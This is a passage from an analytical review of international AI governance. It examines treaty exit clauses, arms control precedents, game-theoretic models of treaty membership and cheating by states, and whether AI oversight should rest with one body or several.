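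Evidence from constitutions partly supports both sides. Ginsburg and Versteeg (2019), in *From Catalonia to California*, studied how the world's constitutions treated secession between 1789 and 2015. In 2014, the constitutions of 127 of 190 countries did not address secession, 57 banned it openly or by implication, and only five allowed it. Countries that granted a right to secede were more likely to break up, as Sunstein would expect, but their break-ups were less violent. Explicit bans were associated with lower public support for secession. Silence and vague bans were associated with more violence and did not improve the secessionists' chances.

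These are correlations based on very few countries with a right to secede, and drafters may have granted the right because the country was already likely to split. The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia both had such a clause but had many other reasons to fall apart. Ginsburg and Versteeg also reason that a region strong enough to stand alone can leave without the right, so the demand for it should come from a region that is weak now but expects to become stronger. In an AI agreement, that might be a state whose developers are behind but catching up.

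### What happens when a treaty has no exit clause

Exit clauses are much more common in treaties than in constitutions. Leventoglu and colleagues cite a figure from Helfer that 60% of a random sample of 142 international agreements had one. They suggest a right to leave a treaty is more credible than a constitutional one, because forcing a sovereign state to stay is difficult and treaties create fewer ties than a shared government does. States also negotiate treaties voluntarily, whereas many federations began when a dominant power granted some autonomy to regions it already ruled. An AI authority founded by treaty would be closer to the voluntary case.

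*In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, quotes Helfer's point that a state can use an exit clause without the other parties' consent. In Helfer's account, such a clause works partly as insurance, because governments are more willing to join a treaty or accept demanding terms if they can leave should it turn out badly. But they may also leave as soon as the terms become inconvenient.

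If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) provides default rules:

- Article 54 lets a party withdraw as the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.
- Article 56 covers treaties with no provision on termination or withdrawal. A party may not withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. It must then give at least twelve months' notice.
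- Article 62 concerns a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. A party may withdraw on this ground only if the original circumstances were an essential basis for its consent and the change radically transforms what it still has to do.

An AI treaty that omitted an exit clause would be hard to leave lawfully. When North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that all the other parties would have to agree. But a powerful government that believed its security was at stake might leave anyway or cheat. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, although it accepts much of it as customary law.

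*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that Article 62 might apply if a state outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. This seems doubtful, because negotiators who had discussed that danger would have foreseen it. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to end a treaty on Danube dams on this ground, partly because new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen. A court could reject a government's appeal to new evidence about the risks or benefits of AI for the same reason. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) reports that legal scholars disagree about whether Article 62 is valid and applicable in practice, so the founders of an AI authority would be unwise to rely on it.

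### How arms control treaties handle withdrawal

States have written exit clauses into treaties that limited military technology. The Washington Naval Treaty restricted the large warships of five powers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted American and Soviet missile defences, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) reduced the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. The exit rules in these treaties differ from each other and from those in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

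| Treaty | Duration | Grounds for leaving | Notice | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Until the end of 1936, then until a party ends it | None required | Two years | Japan gave notice in December 1934 |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years, then indefinite after a decision in 1995 | Extraordinary events that jeopardise a state's supreme interests | Three months | North Korea, whose withdrawal many states do not recognise |
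| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Same as the NPT | Six months | The United States gave notice in December 2001 |
| START (1991) | 15 years, with possible five-year extensions | Same as the NPT | Six months | No withdrawal; expired in 2009 |

Finke lists six months' notice for the NPT, but Article X of that treaty requires three. The paper also gives the Washington treaty's minimum term as about 14 years in one sentence and 24 in another. Article XXIII allowed the treaty to end no earlier than 31 December 1936, a little over 13 years after it entered into force.

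Requiring "extraordinary events" is a much weaker condition than Buchanan's demand for a grievance. A state can leave without having been wronged, and it decides for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger. The other parties can dispute its reasons, but it does not need a court's approval. The requirement mainly makes a government explain its decision. An AI treaty with the same wording would let a member leave because a rival had made a technical breakthrough, even if nobody had broken the rules.

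The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty shows how little such a clause restrains a determined government. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the United States from developing defences against attacks by terrorists or hostile states. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and two days later the United States began building interceptor silos in Alaska. Russia responded that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a further arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force. But the two countries still cooperated on arms control, and their presidents had signed another treaty reducing their nuclear forces three weeks before the withdrawal took effect.

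The Washington treaty, by contrast, let no party leave during the minimum term, and one party's notice ended the treaty for all of them. A party that thought changed circumstances had affected its naval security could call a conference to reconsider the limits, and the treaty provided for another conference after eight years to consider technical developments. These provisions gave members a formal voice before they had a right to leave. They did not satisfy Japan, which objected to having a smaller allowance of warships than Britain and the United States. Japan gave two years' notice, which left time for negotiations in London, but it walked out of them in January 1936.

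Parties can also stop cooperating without using the exit clause. START's successor, New START, allowed withdrawal on three months' notice. In 2023 Russia accused the United States of violating the treaty, but it suspended its participation rather than withdrawing. The treaty had no provision for suspension, so Russia remained formally bound while American inspectors could no longer visit its bases. New START has since expired.

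### A proposed exit clause for an AI agreement

Most proposals for limiting AI pay little attention to how the limits should end. Finke considers how to end an agreement that caps the compute a developer may use to train an AI system. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, while some states with much less AI capability stay outside. In this scenario, no member can switch off another's chips, so members comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. Finke also assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China and that governments regard AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s.

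The agreement would raise the cap in steps as the members met "relaxation conditions". Finke ranks four criteria for judging possible conditions. The most important is accuracy, which means that a condition reflects whether the dangers have become manageable, even when companies try to meet it without making their systems safer. The second is preservation of sovereignty, which means that a government can leave if its assessment of AI changes. The third is verifiability, which means that all members can tell when they have met the condition. The fourth is precedent, which means that earlier agreements have used the condition successfully.

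| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
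| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. The paper rates the precedent for having no condition as low in its text but medium in its table. An absence of incidents gets a medium score for accuracy, but Finke doubts it would show that unrestricted development is safe. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents deliberately.

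Preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, scores highest on accuracy but is hard to define. For example, members might require a system that attackers cannot trick into producing harmful output. In a test Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A government that had raised the limit after the first result would have acted too early.

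Finke therefore recommends agreeing on restrictions first and choosing the conditions for lifting them later. States also protected the ozone layer in stages, signing a general convention in 1985 and agreeing on binding restrictions two years later, but an AI agreement would need its restrictions from the start. It would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI systems beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

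Finke includes the withdrawal clause mainly because a state outside the agreement might catch up, and would leave it out if no such state existed. Leventoglu and colleagues' model suggests another reason to keep it, which is that a weaker state may fear domination by the other members and refuse to join if it cannot leave. A lawful exit also gives a dissatisfied government an alternative to cheating, and giving notice warns the other members, whereas secret defection would not.

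### Testing the four months

Finke bases the notice period on the time needed to build a data centre. He imagines an outside state that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build the facilities. Members should be free of the limit soon enough to stay ahead of that state. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre would take twelve months.

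This calculation leaves out the time members need to discover the project and decide how to respond. Members are free before the outsider finishes building only if discovery, decision and notice together take less time than construction. If construction and notice each take four months, members who discovered the project and decided immediately would be free only as the outsider finished. If construction takes twelve months, they would have almost eight months to discover the project and decide. A four-month notice period is therefore too long for the fastest case and shorter than necessary for a gigawatt data centre.

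Missing that deadline might not matter much. The outsider would still have to train its model, and a training run at the limit would only match what members may already do. But an outsider might rent existing data centres instead of building its own, in which case construction time would not be a useful guide. Finke accepts that the calculation would change if members could monitor or prevent the growth of computing capacity elsewhere. Earlier warning would allow a longer notice period.

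Notice also protects the remaining members from the one that leaves, and four months may be very little time for that. If the agreement limited only training, a departing state could buy chips and build data centres during the notice period and begin a larger training run on the day it became free, much as the United States was ready to build its silos when the ABM Treaty ended. The others would probably expect this and give notice within days, so one withdrawal could end the whole agreement in little more than four months. A longer period would leave more time for negotiation, although two years' notice did not keep Japan in the naval treaty. Members could allow short notice when inspectors confirmed an outside threat and require a year's notice in other cases.

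Precedent does not settle how long the notice period should be, because negotiators clearly adapt it to the subject, and few subjects have changed as quickly as AI. According to Finke, four months falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analyses, so most of them require longer notice. (The 86 are probably the agreements with exit clauses in the sample of 142 that Helfer cites, since they make up 61% of it.) Huysmans and Crombez note that more than half of the agreements in a sample Koremenos studied depart from the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months.

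The five-year term may matter more than the notice period. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, as estimates cited by Ho and colleagues suggest, a fixed cap would allow training about 300 times as effective at the end of the term as at the start. The rule for ending the agreement also favours the members that worry least about AI. A government that wanted the limits gone could let the agreement expire without withdrawing, by rejecting every proposed condition and refusing the two-year extension.

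## Mathematical models of joining, staying and defecting

Whether members use a right to leave depends on what they would gain by leaving. The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore model how large a political union can grow before its people prefer to divide it. Scott Barrett, also an economist, models how many states join an environmental treaty when outsiders share its benefits. The AI researchers Onni Aarne and James Petrie model whether two powers that have agreed to limit AI would secretly break the agreement. Nobody has measured the quantities in these models for AI, so the models are more useful for showing which quantities matter than for making predictions.

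### How large a union can grow

In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), Alesina and Spolaore weigh two effects of a country's size. A larger country spreads the cost of government over more taxpayers, but it also has to govern people whose preferences vary more.

The model places everyone evenly along a line of length 1. A person's position represents both where they live and the kind of government they want. A country is a stretch of the line with its government in the middle. Each government costs K, whatever the country's size, and everyone in the country pays the same tax. A person at distance l from the government also loses g × l, because its policies suit them less the farther away they are.

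In a country of size s, each person pays K/s in tax. Distances from the government range from 0 to s/2, so the average is s/4. The average person's total cost is therefore:

gs/4 + K/s

The first term rises with size and the second falls. The total is lowest when g/4 = K/s², which gives s = 2√(K/g). If g = 100 and K = 1, the best size is 0.2, so the efficient number of countries is five. The average person then loses 5 through distance and pays 5 in tax.

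#### Why voters choose more countries

*International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1996) assumes that people can create or abolish a country if a majority agrees in every country whose borders would change. If there is no danger of conflict, the number of countries that survives such votes is the whole number closest to √(g/2K). With the same figures, this is √50, or about 7.07, so the stable number is seven rather than five.

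Each additional country raises everyone's tax by 1. The table compares this with what people gain by having a government closer to them.

| Change in number of countries | Average person's gain | Median voter's gain | Extra tax | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 1 | Approved |
| 6 to 7 | 0.60 | 1.19 | 1 | Approved |
| 7 to 8 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1 | Rejected |

The median voter gains twice as much from a new border as the average person does. The border brings most people closer to a government but leaves a minority who used to live near one further away. The majority has no reason to consider how much that minority loses.

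Secession without anyone's permission is much harder in this model. Alesina and Spolaore call a country secession-free if no group would want to break away and form a new one. In the worked example, every country is secession-free if the world has three or more. With five countries, the most promising breakaway group would contain about 8% of the world's people, and each of them would pay about 12 in tax instead of 5. Small groups therefore have no reason to leave the efficient arrangement on their own, though majorities could still agree to redraw the borders.

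A lower fixed cost leads to more countries. If K fell to 0.25, the stable number would rise from 7 to 14. This is discouraging for a single AI authority, because an inspectorate and a testing laboratory probably cost little compared with what governments expect to gain from AI. Governments that disagreed about how strict the rules should be could therefore afford separate bodies.

#### Conflict, compensation and rulers

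Danger from outside favours larger unions. If people from different countries come into conflict with probability p, and each has resources e at stake, the stable number of countries becomes the whole number closest to √((g − pe)/2K). With pe = 50, it falls from seven to five. People in a larger country meet fewer foreigners and pay less each for defence. The model therefore predicts that countries will break up when the danger of conflict falls, which Alesina and Spolaore consider consistent with the new states that appeared after the Cold War. By the same reasoning, fear of a rival bloc could hold together an AI authority that covered only one bloc, but not a worldwide authority, which would have no rival.

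A union might also pay dissatisfied regions to stay. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012) argues that such payments could in theory prevent every inefficient break-up, but a region may not believe the payments will continue. Once the region has given up the chance to leave, the centre can change taxes much more easily than the region can change borders. Outside guarantees can help. In 1971, Italy and Austria signed a treaty that promised more autonomy to the German-speaking province of Bolzano and referred disputes to the International Court of Justice. An AI authority that promised a reluctant member extra money or chips might need a similar guarantee.

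The prediction of too many small units depends on who decides and what they decide about. Spolaore explains that rulers who want to maximise their own revenue tend to create countries that are too large, because they care less about whether distant subjects like their policies. Etro (2003), in *Globalization and Political Geography*, lets voters choose how much their government spends and finds that countries can then be inefficiently large if public services are poor substitutes for private goods. Spolaore also cites some local evidence for the original prediction from Hayashi, Nishikawa and Weese, who found that Japan had too many municipalities.

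The model's weakest assumption when applied to AI is that people benefit only from their own government. A region that secedes loses the old government's services and has to pay for new ones, but a state that left an AI authority would keep much of the safety the authority provides. The model also gives every person equal weight, so it can't show why losing the United States or China would matter more than losing a small member.

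### Why treaties attract few members

When states cooperate over a shared resource such as the ozone layer, each can do even better by leaving the effort to the others. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett) starts from this problem. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a simpler version in which all states are alike and every payoff is linear.

Suppose that a state gives up 2.5 units of benefit when it contributes, and that each contribution gives every state 1 unit, including states that contribute nothing. No state would contribute alone, since it would give up 2.5 units to receive 1. The members of a treaty decide together, so they contribute only if they are better off when all of them do. This requires at least three members.

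| Members of the treaty | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (they do not contribute) | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4 |

A treaty with three members is stable. If one leaves, the other two stop contributing and the leaver gets nothing, so it prefers to stay. A treaty with four members is unstable. If one leaves, the other three still gain by continuing, so the leaver receives 3 without contributing, more than the 1.5 it received as a member.

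This calculation does not depend on the number of states in the world, so there would still be only three members with 100 states. With ten states, the three members receive 0.5 each and the seven outsiders receive 3 each, a total of 22.5. If all ten contributed, the total would be 75.

In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of contributing divided by the benefit to each state. A higher cost therefore produces a larger treaty. If contributing cost 9.5 instead of 2.5, all ten states would join, but together they would gain only 5. Barrett concludes that a treaty can include nearly every country only when the total gains from cooperation are small.

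#### Threats that states would not carry out

States deal with each other repeatedly, so they might threaten to punish a cheat permanently, as in de Figueiredo and Weingast's first game. Barrett objects that states can always renegotiate. After one state has cheated, the others also suffer from the breakdown, and everyone would gain by starting again.

He therefore looks for punishments that the other states would want to carry out. In one such punishment, the cheat contributes alone for a period. With the figures above, each of the punishing states receives 1 during that period. If there are three states in total, the punishing states would get only 0.5 each by forgiving the cheat immediately, so they prefer to punish it. If there are four, they would get 1.5 each by forgiving it, so the threat is not credible. When each contribution is worth the same to contributors and non-contributors,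 as it is here, this limit of three states is the same as the limit for joining.

This result bears on a dispute about whether treaties need enforcement. Chayes and Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that states generally keep their treaties without sanctions, which treaties seldom authorise. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply because they avoid agreements that demand much of them. More demanding agreements would offer larger gains but would need enforcement, which states are unable or unwilling to provide.

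Barrett thinks both sides missed the distinction between breaking a treaty and never joining it. In his model of ten states, every state complies with any treaty it signs, but seven sign none. He agrees with Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that cooperation is usually shallow, but suspects that free-riding may explain this better than weak enforcement does. An AI treaty could therefore have full compliance and still achieve little, either because it requires only what its members would have done anyway or because the most important states have not joined.

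#### Broad and shallow agreements

An agreement that asks less of its members can attract more of them. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) reviews a model in which states choose how much effort to make and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. If the members choose the efforts that are best for them as a group, at most three states join. Harstad also considers shallower agreements, in which each member gives the others' interests a weight w between 0 and 1. The largest stable membership is then 1 + 2/w.

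The agreement has three members when the weight w is 1, five when it is 0.5, and nine when it is 0.25. Each member's effort is proportional to w times the number of other members, which equals 2 in all three cases. Each member therefore does as much in the shallowest agreement as in the deepest, and total effort is three times as large in the shallowest because it has three times as many members.

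This result depends on the agreement staying shallow. Once nine states had joined, they would all gain by agreeing to do more, and states that expected this would be less willing to join. An AI agency that began with light duties and gained powers later, as Belfield proposes, could face this problem.

#### Ways to bring in more states

A treaty might require a minimum number of members before it takes effect. Suppose Barrett's treaty required all ten states. If one refused to join, the other nine would lower the requirement, because they would receive 6.5 each with the treaty and nothing without it. The state that refused would then get 9, instead of the 7.5 it would have had as a member. The requirement deters refusal only if the other states can commit to abandoning the treaty. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their minimum, which suggests that the minimum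 often helps states to coordinate but does little to prevent free-riding.

Penalties on outsiders can work better. A state that joins Barrett's treaty gives up 2.5 and gains 1 from its own contribution, a net loss of 1.5. Any penalty above 1.5 for staying out would make every state join, whatever the others did. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free-riding under the Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-depleting chemicals. But sanctions also hurt the states that impose them, and an outsider loses little if only three small countries refuse to trade with it.

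William Nordhaus applied this idea to global warming in 2015. In his model of a "climate club", members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from outsiders. No coalition that cut emissions substantially was stable without the tariff, but small tariffs could support a large coalition. Higher carbon prices required higher tariffs.

Members can also reserve benefits for themselves. In Barrett's example, a benefit worth more than 1.5 to each member has the same effect as a penalty of that size. His model assumes that there are no such benefits, which he says makes it unsuitable for trade agreements. An AI authority that reserved chips or advanced models for its members would probably attract states that are behind in AI more than the leaders, which already have both. Penalties have a similar weakness, because a leading state can better withstand a ban on importing AI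 technology.

States may also think further ahead than Barrett assumes. A member of a four-state treaty can leave safely because the other three will continue. But if one of six members leaves, the remaining treaty of five is unstable, and members would keep leaving until three remained. The first to leave would end up with a payoff of 3 instead of the 3.5 it had as a member, so a state that foresees this will stay. In Barrett's example, treaties of three, six and nine members are stable for this reason. Harstad reports stable sizes of 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20 for the model with rising costs. A large treaty can therefore last if each member believes that its departure would lead others to leave.

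States could also form several treaties. Harstad criticises most of this literature for allowing only one coalition, and cites a 2006 paper by Asheim and colleagues in which two agreements can leave every country better off than a single global one. To illustrate with Barrett's figures, suppose nine of the ten states form three separate treaties of three. If a member leaves, its treaty collapses and its payoff falls from 6.5 to 6, so nobody leaves. The ten states receive 67.5 in total, three times as much as with one treaty and 90% of the possible gain. Fragmentation helps here because each small group depends on every member. The advantage would disappear if the groups needed common rules, or if developers could move to the one state outside the treaties.

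#### How far the result applies to AI

Many real treaties have far more members than the theory's limit of three, which economists have called a paradox. Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, for example. Barrett argues that protecting the ozone layer was so cheap compared with its benefits that every industrial country would have banned the chemicals even if no other country had. The treaty's main tasks were to bring in poorer countries and to stop production from moving to non-members. The climate treaties fit the theory better. Harstad notes that only 37 countries accepted binding cuts under the Kyoto Protocol, while the Paris Agreement includes almost every country but lets each choose its own pledge. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus on small coalitions, and so the exact limit of three,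 depends on the particular equations economists chose.

Barrett's weakest assumption, when applied to AI, is that each contribution adds the same amount of benefit. This may be roughly right for some harms, such as criminal misuse of AI, if each additional state that controls its developers reduces the danger a little. It would be wrong if a single uncontrolled training run could cause a global catastrophe. Suppose that the ten states gain nothing unless all of them contribute. A member that left would lose its payoff of 7.5 and gain nothing, so a treaty of all ten would be stable. But any one state could prevent the treaty from working, or demand large concessions for joining.

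States have more reason to stay in an AI agreement if they believe that one defector could endanger everyone, including itself. Governments that see AI mainly as a source of ordinary harms and large profits would have the usual reasons to free-ride.

### When two powers would keep an AI agreement

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models an agreement between two powers to limit how they develop and use AI, and includes the danger that defection poses to the defector. Devices in the powers' AI chips help verify compliance. Each power can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once one discovers that the other has cheated, it abandons the limits too, and the two race.

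The model has four quantities:

- Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each power.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, which is worth 0.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the power that cheats first would win the race.

Losing the race is also worth 0. A power that cheats can therefore expect U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), and the agreement is stable if this is less than the value of cooperating:

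U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest that U(W) might be at most 1.5 and P(doom) at least 0.1. Cheating would then be worthwhile only if a government believed that its chance of winning, P(W|D), was above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. If the other side discovered the violation almost immediately, the two would start the race nearly level, and that chance would be close to 0.5. Slower discovery would give the cheating government a longer lead and a better chance.

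The two estimates rest on limited evidence. The value for P(doom) comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The paper argues that the risk would be higher without international coordination. The value for U(W) is a compromise between different assumptions about what states want. A state that cared only about keeping its present position would put it near 1, while one that valued every additional resource equally might put it between 2 and 10. At 2, the highest safe value of P(W|D) falls to 0.56, so a state with a small head start would be tempted to cheat.

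Aarne and Petrie also write that cooperation is stable, whatever the chance of winning, if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W), but this does not follow from their inequality. A power certain to win would keep the agreement only if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) were less than 1, so the correct condition is that P(doom) is greater than 1 − 1/U(W). If winning is worth 4, the printed rule requires a risk above 25% and the correct one a risk above 75%. With a 30% risk and a 90% chance of winning, cheating would be worth about 2.5, yet the agreement would count as stable under the printed rule. When U(W) is below 2, as in their main example, the printed rule is only stricter than necessary.

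#### What losing the race is worth

The model's weakest assumption is that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since a state would probably prefer domination by a rival to destruction by an AI system. They expect that a more realistic assumption would make cheating somewhat more tempting, but they do not calculate the effect.

The calculation is a simple extension of their model. If losing is worth L, the agreement is stable when:

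(1 − P(doom)) × [P(W|D) × U(W) + (1 − P(W|D)) × L] < 1

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Value of losing | Agreement is stable if the cheat's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

A power that trusts its rival to treat it decently if it loses has less reason to keep the agreement. When losing is worth 0.5, the threshold in the main example falls from 0.74 to 0.61, and a cheat would need only a modest lead to reach it. In the last row the threshold is below one half, so a power would prefer an equal race to the agreement, and even instant detection would not deter it from cheating. With the values in the main example, this happens once losing is worth more than about 0.72.

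Another simplification biases the model in the same direction. Aarne and Petrie point out that a power with a large lead could give up part of it to develop AI more carefully. This would make its risk of catastrophe lower than the model assumes, and cheating more attractive.

#### Persuading the leader to join

Aarne and Petrie treat joining an agreement as the same choice between racing and cooperating, but with unequal starting positions. They think a power with an 80% chance of winning the race might still join. With the values in their main example, it would not, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, more than cooperating. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if the other side offered concessions that raised the value of cooperating above 1.08.

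Concessions of that size seem feasible, but each government would decide whether to keep the agreement based on its own estimate of its chance of winning. Two rivals could each believe they had a 75% chance, and neither would then keep the agreement. Better information about each other's progress would help if it corrected such mistakes, but it could also encourage the leader to defect by showing how far ahead it was.

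#### More than two powers

With more powers in the race, each has a smaller chance of winning, but the winner gains more. Suppose that n equal powers would share the benefits of AI equally under an agreement, that the winner of a race would take everything, and that each power values every unit of benefit equally. Winning is then worth n times a power's share under the agreement, and each power's chance of winning a fair race is 1/n. If losing is worth 0 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a power gains by cheating once its chance of winning exceeds about 1.11 times 1/n. This threshold is 0.56 for two powers and 0.22 for five.

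In this extension of Aarne and Petrie's model, the relative advantage that a cheat needs is therefore the same for any number of powers. But a larger agreement includes more governments that might be tempted. If each of ten members had an independent 5% chance of finding such an advantage, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 40%.

#### Slow or unreliable detection

The chance of catching a cheat appears only indirectly in Aarne and Petrie's inequality, through P(W|D). Harstad includes it directly in a model of repeated cooperation, where a cheat gains for one period and the others discover it with probability q. Suppose that they then stop cooperating permanently. If cheating multiplies a state's payoff by r for one period, and δ is again the weight it gives to the next period, Harstad's condition for keeping the agreement becomes:

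q ≥ (r − 1)(1 − δ)/δ

If cheating doubles the payoff and δ is 0.9, the others need to catch only one violation in nine to deter it. If δ is 0.5, they must catch every violation. If cheating triples the payoff and δ is 0.5, even catching every violation is not enough.

How many violations inspectors must catch therefore depends heavily on δ. A modest inspectorate could deter most cheating among governments that expect many more rounds of AI development. If governments expect the next large training run to settle the contest, inspectors would have to find the violation before the run finished, while the other members could still respond.

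## One AI body or several

The models discussed so far treat an AI authority as a single treaty with members and outsiders, but governments would have to decide whether one body should inspect, license and make rules, or whether several should divide the work. Researchers mostly approach this question by analogy, looking at how institutions for trade, the environment or nuclear energy have fared and asking whether AI is similar enough for the same things to happen. Because the researchers choose the cases, these comparisons can show what has gone wrong before but not how often.

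### What earlier regimes suggest

Cihon and colleagues drew six considerations from the history of international institutions.

| Consideration | Favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules |
| Efficiency and participation | One body | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements burden poorer countries with meetings and reports |
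| Slowness and brittleness | Several bodies | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
| Breadth against depth | Several bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote |
| Forum shopping | Depends on the case | Campaigners got a ban on landmines by moving from a slow forum to a new one |
| Policy coordination | Depends on the case | The ozone treaty encouraged substitute chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, but the UN climate conference has also prompted other organisations to cut emissions |

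Brittleness is the concern most relevant to whether a central body would fall apart. Cihon and colleagues argue that the features that make an institution stable also make it slow to adapt, so it "might break before it bends". The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled in the 1990s to reform how it made rules. A single body also gives lobbyists a single target, although powerful states and companies can also afford to send people to every meeting of a fragmented system. If a prominent AI agency failed publicly, governments might reject better proposals for years afterwards. If it survived but achieved little, it could stand in the way of a replacement.

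The paper adds that a decentralised system would fail in the same way only if all its parts failed at once. This is true only if the parts can replace each other. Suppose five bodies each have an independent 20% chance of failing. If any one of them could do the whole job, the chance of complete failure would be 0.03%. If each had a different job, such as tracking chips or testing models, the chance of at least one job going undone would be 67%. The failures also might not be independent, since a refusal by the United States to cooperate could disable all five.

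The conflict between breadth and depth is harder to resolve through design. A central body is most useful if it is both powerful and inclusive, but strict rules deter the states with the most to lose from them, including the leaders in AI. Cihon and colleagues expect a central body to get either strict rules or wide membership. One way out is to negotiate separate treaties on the testing of autonomous weapons, their use in war, and liability. A major power might ratify one of these even if it would reject all three as a package. In Harstad's model, less demanding agreements likewise attracted more members without reducing what each member did.

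The paper concludes that a well-designed central body could be better than the present patchwork, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". It advises governments to wait before deciding, and meanwhile to monitor whether existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate and fill gaps. *Fragmentation and the Future*, a later version in a peer-reviewed journal, applies the same considerations to machines that could outperform human workers and reaches the same two conclusions. The advice to wait was easier to follow in 2020, when such machines seemed more distant.

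The six considerations have no weights, so they cannot settle the question by themselves. The WTO, the main example of successful centralisation, is also less secure than it looks. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that it may owe its strength to American support, and its appeals court stopped working in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

### Many centres of authority

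The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, doubted that a large problem always needs a single authority. In a *polycentric* system, many centres of authority at different levels make rules for their own domains and take account of one another. As Cihon and colleagues summarise the case for such systems, some centres can act before everyone agrees, try different policies and copy what works. Coordination can also develop from below, as it did when regional and sectoral trade agreements came together in the WTO, though that took decades.

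A polycentric system for AI might have the European Union regulating products, national institutes testing models and the chip-producing countries controlling exports. There would be no single treaty to leave, and a government that disliked one body could keep working with the others. Something like this happened in 2019, when the United States blocked a Canadian and French proposal at the G7 for an international panel on AI, and the negotiations moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The proposal survived, but the United States, its main opponent, had shown that it could influence where the talks took place.

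Cihon and colleagues are unsure whether Ostrom's argument applies to AI. Computing power and expertise are so concentrated that a few great powers could decide which institutions matter. Many AI problems also depend on the same inputs, so separate bodies would keep interfering with each other's work.

Supporters of a central agreement reply that dangerous development would move to countries outside it. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes how this could also drive members out. A member might secretly place research in a country outside the agreement, which would make the others suspicious. Researchers could move there, and companies free of safety costs could undercut companies in member states, which would then lobby their governments to leave. Members would also have to pay to monitor each additional country outside the agreement.

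Whether one body or several would work better depends largely on the harm. Governments can learn from each other's mistakes in regulating fraud or biased hiring tools, because those mistakes are survivable. If one training run could cause a global catastrophe, a single gap in regulation might be enough to allow it. A mixed system could therefore centralise only the control of the largest training runs and leave other problems to many bodies. Even MIRI's researchers expect several agreements, following the precedent of nuclear arms control, where separate treaties created the inspectorate, banned the spread of weapons and reduced the superpowers' arsenals.

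### An agreement run by two powers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal as a full draft treaty. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until this can be done safely, which might take decades.

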